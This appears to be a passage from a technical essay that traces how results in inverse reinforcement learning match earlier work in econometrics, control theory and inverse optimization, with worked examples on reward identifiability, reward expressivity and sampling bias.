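| Burton and Toint's nearest cost (1992) | Ng and Russell's largest gap (2000) | Similar problem, different criterion |
| Kalman's optimality test (1964) | Tests of whether a reward can express a task (2021) | Similar question |

Identification up to shaping is the clearest case of a rediscovered result. Magnac and Thesmar had the theorem for models of discrete choice 19 years before Cao and colleagues proved it for agents with an entropy bonus. Kang credits the economists with the result and Cao and colleagues with stating it explicitly in the language of machine learning. Even earlier, in 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. Magnac and Thesmar added that, for this model and a known environment, no other change to the reward does.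 Cao and colleagues went beyond that theorem with their results on several environments.

Adversarial IRL is a less obvious case. Kang shows that, with deterministic outcomes and perfect training, the score that the method's classifier gives to a step converges to log π(a|s), the logarithm of the expert's choice probability. Hotz and Miller's method starts from the same quantity. Adversarial IRL can handle camera images and other data that are too complex for a table of frequencies, but it gets no more information out of the choices.

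Most early IRL methods guess a reward, solve the forward problem, compare the result with the data and guess again. Rust's 1987 algorithm has the same nested structure. Dvijotham and Todorov presented their fastest algorithm as the first inverse method that avoids solving the forward problem. In a grid world with uniform passive dynamics, it gave the same answer as the maximum-entropy method about 20 times faster. This approach was new within IRL, but economists had already avoided the forward problem in the 1990s by computing values directly from observed choice frequencies. For the regulator, the formula q = k(k − 2a) also avoids it. Dvijotham and Todorov's algorithm differs from both because it relies on the special form of its MDP to make the likelihood convex.

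The word "anticipated" fits inverse optimization less well. Dong classifies IRL as inverse optimization and calls the match an "explicit formulation", meaning Ng and Russell's paper already has that form. But Ahuja and Orlin's general treatment of inverse linear programs came out a year after theirs. Burton and Toint published earlier, but they chose among the many possible answers by a different rule.

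### What machine learning left aside

Kalman began by asking whether a control law was optimal for some cost in a fixed class. IRL usually assumes that the expert is optimal or soft-optimal, so the question does not arise. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) returns to it in a different form and gives efficient algorithms that decide whether any reward captures a given task in a given environment and return one if it exists.

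The house with two rooms shows how a task can fail this test. Suppose a designer will accept an agent that stays where it is forever or one that paces between the rooms forever, but not one that goes to a particular room and stays there. If the first two policies are both optimal, then staying and moving are both best actions in each room. Every combination of these actions is then optimal too, including the ones the designer rejects, so no reward for states and actions expresses this preference. Kalman asked a similar question about a controller that somebody has already observed, rather than about what a designer wants from an agent. His test can show that no cost in the assumed class makes that controller optimal.

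For a time, researchers also stopped reporting the whole set of solutions, and most methods after Ng and Russell's return a single reward. A common measure of success, the inverse learning error described by Arora and Doshi, made this easy to overlook. It compares the value of the expert's policy with the value of the policy learned from the inferred reward, both computed with the true reward. The error is zero for any reward that leads to the expert's behaviour, as it would be for every allowed Q₁₂ for the mass on the track. It is a sensible test of imitation, but it can't detect a wrong explanation of the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli now start from the full set of rewards that fit, as Ahmadi and colleagues do for costs in linear programs.

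### What machine learning added

Learning from samples without a model of the dynamics raises a difficulty that Kalman did not face. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, and γ = 0.9. The next state then adds 4.5 to the action's value on average, but each recorded transition shows only one outcome, which adds either 0 or 9. The correct value differs from each of these by 4.5, so its average squared error is 20.25, while a wrong value function that assigns 5 to both states has zero error.

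A program that minimizes this error will therefore tend to make the values of possible next states too similar, however many transitions it uses. Two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state would remove the bias, but a record of someone's behaviour seldom contains them. Kang derives a correction that works with single outcomes. An analyst who knows the transition probabilities can avoid the problem by averaging over the outcomes.

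Machine learning also added rich features. The classical theory took the state variables as given. Dvijotham and Todorov called choosing features one of the biggest unsolved problems in machine learning, and found that adapting features to the data was essential in problems with continuous states. Neural networks have since made it practical to learn a reward from images.

The statistical guarantees are also new. Econometricians had studied how their estimates behave as the data grow without limit. Recent work, such as that of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, bounds the error after a given number of demonstrations.

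Some of the recent work brings the separate literatures together. Keshavarz and colleagues had already applied one method to consumers' purchases, controllers and network flows in 2011. Kang's 2026 lecture notes prove that economists and machine-learning researchers use the same probabilistic model, then derive the methods of both fields from it. The notes have no section on control theory, so a student could learn from them why choices leave a potential undetermined without learning that some control laws have no acceptable cost. Rawat and Rust also cover economics and machine learning, from the economists' side, and Dong connects IRL to operations research. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* draws on a wider range of fields, citing Kalman, the 1994 book by Boyd and colleagues, two surveys of IRL and a review of inverse optimization.
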